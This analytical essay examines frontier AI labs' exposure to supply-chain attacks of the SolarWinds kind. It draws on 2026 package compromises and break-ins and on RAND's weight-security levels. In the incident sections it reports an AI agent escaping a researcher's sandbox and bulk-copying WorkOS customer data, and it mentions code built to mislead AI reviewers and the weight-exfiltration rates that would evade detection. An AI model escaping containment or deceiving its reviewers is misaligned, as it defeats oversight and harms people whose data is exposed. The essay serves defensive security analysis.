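Firmware and drivers, the low-level software that operates AI chips, handle the weights while a model runs, at a level most security tools can't monitor. A subverted driver could in principle read or change the weights. But writing one would take deep knowledge of the chips, and the attackers would have trouble sending it commands on a server without internet access. A state might still think it worth the effort, because a few chipmakers supply most of the industry.

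Cloud controls, chip software and some packages therefore operate closest to the model weights. An intruder who got in through one of the other products would usually have to reach the weights in stages, as the SVR moved from Orion to the sign-on server and then to email.

### From a security scanner to an unreleased model

The incident with the longest chain of suppliers began in March 2026 with LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects programs to AI services. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that checked their code (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). Their build process did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which let the scanner read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

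The attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions that stole credentials from the machines they ran on. The company found no malicious code in its main source repository, which had also been true at SolarWinds.

One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, but Mercor did not confirm this. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach also led OpenAI and Anthropic to investigate. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* relays a WIRED report that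 OpenAI was checking whether its training data had leaked. Some of the labs' methods may therefore have leaked through Mercor without a breach of the labs themselves.

In April a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its ability to find security flaws. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web.

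If these accounts are right, a flaw in a code scanner's security eventually helped outsiders find an unreleased AI model. It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained Mercor's data, which is the weakest part of the story. But Anthropic could have vetted Mercor carefully and still not thought to ask about a scanner used by the makers of a software package that Mercor used.

### Malicious packages near the signing keys

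A week after the LiteLLM attack, the process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps automatically downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a package that programs use to make web requests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that experts blamed North Korean hackers.

The signing process had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's software to Mac computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the timing of the steps that the attackers probably did not get the certificate. The company replaced it anyway, and found no sign that anyone had altered its published apps or accessed user data.

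Of the lab incidents described here, this one most resembles SolarWinds, because outside code ran where the lab prepares its products for release. With the certificate, the attackers could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine, but they would still have had to persuade people to install it, which the SVR never had to do.

Six weeks later another infected package, from a collection called TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware took credentials from code repositories that the two employees could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also contained signing certificates for several of OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace those too. OpenAI found no evidence of access to user data or production systems. After the Axios incident it had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the download,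 but these two computers didn't have them yet.

The same campaign published a malicious version of a package belonging to Mistral, a French AI developer, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In that case the lab was the supplier, and developers who used its package were at risk.

One of OpenAI's new settings makes its systems wait before they accept a new version of a package. CPO Magazine reports that the bad Axios versions were available for about three hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them. Avoiding SUNBURST would have required a wait of almost nine months.

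### In through the office software

In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity company only a few months old, told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems as part of a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Its researchers had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site that summarised a Washington Post report. They then used AI agents to attack the commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models.

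TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems but said that these did not include source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day". It is unclear from this account how long the agents could read before anyone stopped them.

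Both companies had an interest in how the story was told. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought Anthropic could have done much better, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

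Cathedral used existing flaws rather than tampering with a supplier's product, but the result was similar to what the SVR achieved in Washington. A spy would search the messages and transcripts for training methods. A capable state could presumably do at least as much as a new company with AI agents.

Three researchers in India broke into OpenAI's systems in July. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes the break-in as showing how vulnerable labs are. According to Infobae, the researchers began with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours, after spending less than $3,000 on AI. It isn't clear that a supplier was at fault, but the case shows how quickly attackers can get from an outlying system to a lab's code.

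In another October incident, an intruder went on to change software. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the account given by Cursor, a customer that makes an AI programming tool. In that account, the intruder used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to open a store of records from Cursor's coding agent, some of which contained credentials. The intruder then used those credentials to put a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the cache of the marketplace where Cursor's users get extensions.

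### How quickly did anyone notice?

Detection times ranged from under an hour to months, though the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Incident | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM package, March 2026 | about 40 minutes | How long the bad versions were available, by the company's account |
| Axios package, March 2026 | about 3 hours | How long the bad versions were available |
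| WorkOS, October 2026 | 5 days | First known access to an internal sales tool until discovery |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | 16 days | Mixpanel's discovery of its breach until OpenAI received the affected data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | up to 3 weeks | First access until Bloomberg's report, when the group still had access |
| Three AI hosting firms, 2026 | months | How long attackers stole customers' prompts |

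The figure for LiteLLM may be too low. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first bad version appeared, and only because a mistake in the malware crashed their machine. The SVR had designed both SUNSPOT and SUNBURST to avoid this kind of accident.

The intruder at WorkOS was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's testing environment, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the company noticed the intrusion on the day the agent began copying customer records in bulk, five days after its first access. An intruder who took a few records a week, as the SVR did with email, would not have caused that spike in copying.

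Mixpanel analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The data stolen from Mixpanel included names, email addresses and account numbers, but no chats, passwords or keys, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The main danger was that someone would use this data to send convincing fraudulent emails. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the breach began with a fraudulent text message. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

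The hosting firms took longest to catch their intruders. They run models for other businesses, and customers' prompts can contain confidential work. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that outside researchers discovered the theft.

### Would an SVR operation look like these?

These incidents were probably not operations like SolarWinds. Most of the people behind them were criminals, security researchers or curious outsiders. The LiteLLM attackers tried to collect passwords from everyone who installed the package, which made them likely to be caught quickly, whereas the SVR ignored nearly all the customers it could have entered. The Axios attack is more relevant because of North Korea's suspected role, but the package had a huge number of users, and there is no public evidence that the attackers chose OpenAI in particular.

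For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that the weights appear to have stayed safe. Infobae describes each lab as two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that pays salaries and sells licences with ordinary business software. It argues that the first company's defences stopped recent intrusions, but there is little sign that the intruders seriously tested them. Cathedral was working under the rules of a reward programme and says it kept its access to a minimum, and the package attackers were collecting whatever passwords they could find.

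State-linked attackers still target suppliers. A group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state took part in the compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The security company Wiz has since seen the group pursue other software vendors to reach their customers' data.

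The public record also includes only the operations that someone noticed. In November 2020, a list of supplier breaches at federal agencies would have left out the Orion compromise, even though the SVR had by then been reading the Justice Department's email for six months.

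## Could a frontier AI lab resist one?

A lab that isolated its model weights roughly as governments isolate classified files could probably keep an operation like SolarWinds from stealing them. Few labs, if any, seem to have gone that far. Isolation would protect training methods less well, because researchers have to discuss them with one another. Limiting outgoing data also would not stop an intruder from altering a model.

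### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), drawing on interviews with 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level specifies the attacks a system should be able to stop and the minimum measures needed to stop them. The measures are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

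| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Intelligence agencies, the best of which can run over 100 such operations a year |
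| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The top few services, working on the handful of targets they care about most |

RAND describes its top security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

### Where SolarWinds falls on the scale

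The SolarWinds operation fits best at SL4. SL3 is too low because the SVR is a leading state service, so the choice is between SL4 and SL5.

There is a case that a lab would need SL5 to resist such an intrusion. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an SL5 lab should expect an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Brad Smith of Microsoft guessed that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds operation, and the SVR kept it up for almost two years. By headcount and duration, it could count as a top-priority operation.

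But the SVR spread that effort over about 109 victims, whereas a top-priority operation would concentrate it on one. Most of the techniques also weren't years ahead of public knowledge. CyberArk had published the method of forging sign-in tokens in 2017, Cobalt Strike was a commercial product, and password guessing is an old technique. There is also no public sign that the SVR bribed an employee or broke into a building, both of which RAND lists among the ways to steal a model.

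SolarWinds itself faced an attack that was harder to stop than the ones its customers faced. The SVR needed the company's build server to reach those customers and spent more than a year preparing to use it, so the attack on SolarWinds was closer to the kind SL5 is meant to stop.

A lab that was one of a hundred targets would therefore need SL4. If a state wanted that particular lab's model, though, it might give the operation top priority, and SL4 would no longer be enough. Thiergart and colleagues expect the incentive to steal models to grow as labs approach automating their own research, because a stolen model could help a rival build the next one.

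### What the levels require of vendor software

RAND cites SolarWinds as an example of an attack through the services and equipment an organisation uses. RAND's lower security levels (SLs) would have done little to prevent such an attack. At SL1, a lab checks a product's reputation before adopting it, and Orion had an excellent reputation. At SL2, the lab's security team also reviews each supplier. At SL3, any supplier whose code or staff could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the lab itself. This requirement is sensible but hard to verify, since even SolarWinds did not know that attackers had compromised its build server.

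The lower levels also call for faster updates. RAND suggests that production systems install security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3. This fixes known flaws sooner, but a lab that updated all its software this quickly would also have installed SUNBURST sooner.

SL4 relies much less on trust in vendors. Only approved programs may run on devices with access to the weights, and each needs a thorough security review first. Suppliers must also meet SLSA, a standard for verifying how a program was built. This addresses the build process, which SUNSPOT attacked, but RAND warns that it doesn't rule out tampering with the source code or a malicious supplier.

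An SL4 lab also keeps the weights on separate machines with a few tightly managed connections. These pass through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary programs, and the cables limit how much data can leave. The lab maintains four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other three fail. But if the lab used a product like Orion to manage several layers, one bad update might open all of those layers.

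To reach SL5, a lab must write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. It must also train its models on a network with no outside connection and have eight independent layers of security. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Every branch of the US military was on SolarWinds' customer list, which is a reason for caution even about reliable sources, although buying the product doesn't mean they vouched for it.

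The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun turning SL5, the top level, into engineering requirements. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The standard is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, with a note that this doesn't imply their endorsement.

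The draft puts training and internal use of the most capable models on a network with no outside connection. Programs can access the weights directly only inside smaller "weight enclaves" on that network. A program can run there only if the lab has approved, tested and signed it, so a vendor's signature would not be enough. Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

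Thiergart and colleagues also want security requirements to reach suppliers' suppliers, down to the "fifth party". That is just far enough to cover the Mercor case, in which Mercor was a third party to Anthropic, LiteLLM a fourth and the Trivy scanner a fifth. The draft mostly refers to existing NIST guidance on how to check such distant suppliers.

SUNBURST might well have passed an enclave's entry tests, because it did nothing for two weeks and avoided machines that looked like test systems. But once inside, it would have had no way to contact its operators.

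### How far have the labs got?

In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few advanced labs might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. If she was right, most labs were at least one level below what they would have needed to resist an operation like SolarWinds.

She described this as her own estimate, because labs don't publish their security levels. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she had a reason to stress the shortfall, but she also worked with people from the labs who knew the systems. The estimate is now about a year and a half old, and labs may have improved since.

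The incidents of 2026 suggest that some SL3 measures were still incomplete. SL3 requires a device to comply with the lab's security policies before it can join the network, but OpenAI had not yet applied its new download settings to the two computers that the TanStack package infected. This gap was in office security, however, and OpenAI may protect its weights much better.

Public commitments are also weakest against states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the ASL-3 Security Standard from an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy. The standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It covered state programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", and it excluded novel chains of attack.

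The SolarWinds intrusion would have fallen outside that commitment. Although the SVR distributed SUNBURST broadly, to thousands of customers it had not individually chosen, it then selected its victims and prepared separate tools for each. The method of entry was also new. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later that would protect against theft by states.

Other developers promise less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

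Competition makes it harder for one lab to get far ahead on security. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main argument was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections and its rivals did not. A lab may reasonably fear that, but competition discourages slow, expensive protections like SL4 and SL5.

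Outsiders can check very little of this. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews are useful, but they don't test the company's defenses by trying to break in. Cathedral's attack on Anthropic's office systems in October 2026 came closer to such a test, though it did not reach the model weights.

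Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of the company's current protections to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can see the complete version. An intruder who got into an employee's account, as the SVR did at many agencies, might therefore be able to read details withheld from outside experts.

### Why a lab might do better than the agencies

A federal agency has to protect thousands of mailboxes that must exchange messages with the outside world, while a lab's most valuable asset is a small number of very large files that hardly anyone needs to read.

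Most people who work with a model only need its answers. RAND proposes that even authorised researchers use the weights through software that makes the weights hard to copy. For example, a researcher could send text to the model and receive text back without opening the file that contains the weights. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people have more flexible access, with 50 allowed to work directly on the weights in an isolated room and 20 able to make copies. An ordinary administrator's password, which was often enough to get into a victim's email in 2020, would not give access to the weights.

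A lab can also disconnect the machines that train its models. Email needs an outside connection, but a training run mainly needs chips, electricity and data, and staff can bring in the data under supervision. As far as is publicly known, the SolarWinds operation did not breach the agencies' classified networks, which are isolated in this way. The SVR's breach of their email therefore doesn't show that well-isolated model weights would be stolen too.

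### How long would it take to steal a model?

An intruder with as much time as the SVR had could steal a large file slowly. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would fill 1,050 gigabytes if each took up one byte. A customer could have had the backdoored Orion file for up to 264 days before anyone exposed it. Copying the whole model in that time would take about 4 gigabytes a day, or 46 kilobytes a second. That is little more than a high-quality music stream uses, and few companies would notice it among their ordinary traffic.

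Now suppose the lab limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. The limit wouldn't affect this intruder, who is taking less than half that much. If he used the whole allowance, he would have the model in 105 days. To make a full copy take longer than 264 days, the lab would have to set the limit below about 4 gigabytes a day.

Even that may be too generous, because an intruder may not need the full file. RAND notes that models can still perform fairly well with only four bits per parameter, which would halve the file in this example. Many models also have parts that handle different inputs, and some of those parts might be useful alone. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the file's size. That would be 105 gigabytes here, and the lab would need a limit of 0.4 gigabytes a day to make the theft last 264 days.

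The table applies several limits to the same model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1,050 GB) | Four-bit copy (525 GB) | One-tenth (105 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 105 days | 53 days | 11 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's SL5 ceiling for an isolated network) | 21 months | 10.5 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the file a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB an hour (RAND's SL3 example for a research server) | 300 years | 150 years | 30 years |

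The SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 one, but SL5 also requires several people to approve anything that leaves, including disks and printed documents.

A limit gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it to look for intruders. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 1% chance of noticing the theft on each day it continues. Their chance of noticing it is about 10% over 11 days, 65% over 105 days (1 − 0.99^105), and more than 99.9% over two years. A careful intruder would try to make the daily chance smaller. A lab that expects to detect intruders slowly needs a much stricter limit than one that expects to catch them within a week.

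RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful precaution that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They could both be right, depending on the machine, since 400 kilobytes an hour is enough for a server used for a few experiments but not for one that answers queries from the public.

For instance, suppose a service gave 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, which are also invented numbers. It would send out 200 gigabytes a day. If the lab set its limit that high, an intruder who could use the full limit to send out pieces of the model would have all of it in a little over five days. Limits therefore give the least protection to the copies of the model that earn the lab money by serving customers.

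One way around this is hardware that uses the weights but never releases them, much as a hardware security module does with a signing key. It isn't ready yet. In 2024, RAND recommended developing it and knew of no existing version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also proposes protecting weights in hardware, and calls securing them against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in the field.

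The other is to stop offering the most valuable model over the internet. The network in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no publicly accessible parts, and they argue that labs will increasingly earn their return by using models for their own research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users. Until there is a good way to do this, a lab would have to choose between selling access to its best model and giving it the strongest known protection.

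### What limits on outgoing data can't stop

An intruder can alter a model without taking any data out, so even an outbound limit of zero bytes a day wouldn't prevent it.

Other measures help against tampering. At SL3, RAND asks labs to keep a clean reference copy of all software that protects the weights and to compare it often with the software in use. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights take effect only after a delay, such as a day, so that others can see and block them.

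SUNSPOT shows how an intruder might evade the comparison. It put the genuine source file back as soon as each build finished, so an hourly check of the source files would probably have found nothing wrong. A check of the whole server might have found SUNSPOT itself, since the program didn't belong there.

Training data is harder to check than code. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, and having people review at least some of what the screening flags. They acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Isolation doesn't solve this either, because someone eventually has to bring the data in.

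Training methods also get past limits based on file size. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A lab could put its researchers' computers on the isolated network too, as the draft standard would, but the researchers would then have to do their daily work without the internet. A lab is more likely to protect its weights well and discuss its methods on commercial office software, where the SVR had the most success in 2020.

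### Why a lab might still fail

Labs change their systems constantly, and every change can undo a precaution. RAND describes common machine-learning software as less secure than the software most engineers are used to, partly because it is developed quickly and relies on many outside components. RAND also doubts that the most popular platforms would pass an SL4 review. A lab would have to put huge effort into securing them or writing its own, while its rivals kept using the convenient ones.

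Isolated networks leak as well. One expert told RAND that automatic tests on US classified networks detected unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malware, all suspected to be the work of states, that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. According to press reports, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme exploited weaknesses in both isolation and the supply chain. The attackers reportedly compromised five suppliers and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device.

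This is a serious objection to relying on isolation alone, though less serious for theft than for sabotage. Stuxnet needed one delivery to do its damage, while a thief who wants a terabyte of weights would have to get a large disk out, make many trips, or find a connection that stays open.

Staff would also have to accept working conditions that few AI researchers are used to. An SL5 facility has no windows unless safety rules require them, no wireless devices, and a rule that nobody enters alone, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Thiergart said engineers wouldn't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens. Strict rules about who may know what would also slow research. Labs could relax some of these measures, but a patient intruder could look for the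 exceptions.

Expertise is also scarce. RAND expects a security team at SL4 to have about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers firsthand. FireEye had that kind of staff, yet the SVR was in its network for several months before anyone noticed. A younger company might not detect an intrusion any sooner.

RAND's experts disagreed about how hard the problem is. Some thought that RAND's SL3 measures would stop everyone, which is hard to maintain after the SolarWinds intrusion got past several organisations with strong security teams. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and they may be right about a state that is willing to bribe, threaten and break in. Isolation would still be useful against such a state, because it would rule out operations that need fewer resources and force the state to take risks it may not want.

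Labs would probably need government help to fully resist such an intrusion. RAND thought so in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still ask whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without that help. IFP, a US think tank, wants the White House to lead a joint effort by defence, intelligence and science agencies over two to three years. It would cover hardware, software, people, buildings and day-to-day security operations.

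### Does AI help the attacker or the defender more?

AI models have made it much easier to find a way into ordinary office systems. According to Thiergart, by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system that most servers run. In 2026, outsiders used AI to get into Anthropic's office software and one of OpenAI's code repositories within days.

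Those break-ins were fast, but the SolarWinds operation succeeded largely because it was slow and selective. Anthropic and WorkOS both noticed AI agents in their systems. None of these cases shows that an AI agent can stay hidden for nine months, though no one involved seems to have tried to make one do so.

AI could still let the SVR pursue more victims, or put more effort into each, by doing most of the work of preparing separate malware and servers for them. Pursuing more victims would still increase the risk of exposure, so a sensible intruder would instead put more effort into the most important targets, and a frontier lab would be an obvious choice.

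Defenders could use the same skill to inspect the software they install, work that took a large team at FireEye. A lab could have a model analyze the code of every update before anyone runs it and look for odd behavior, such as a monitoring program that waits two weeks and then checks for security tools. In 2020 hardly any customer had the resources to do this for even one update.

An attacker can prepare for AI review by testing the backdoor against commercially available models. A lab has an advantage because it can check updates with a model that nobody outside the lab has. But the attacker can also target the reviewing model. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code written to mislead AI systems that review code. If such code worked, the malicious update would pass the lab's review while also carrying the vendor's signature.

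Labs also give AI agents wide access to internal systems, which puts the agents in much the same position as Orion. An agent that reads code, starts jobs and contacts many machines all day would give an intruder the same kind of cover. The draft standard counts compromised or disobedient models as insider threats, but its first version contains no measures specifically against them. It does keep model-run experiments outside the weight enclaves.

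For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders in a lab's office systems, which contain a lot of commercial software with undiscovered flaws. It may help defenders more inside a weight enclave. If only a few approved programs can run there, a lab could have its models examine every line of those programs, which would leave an intruder's agents far less to exploit.
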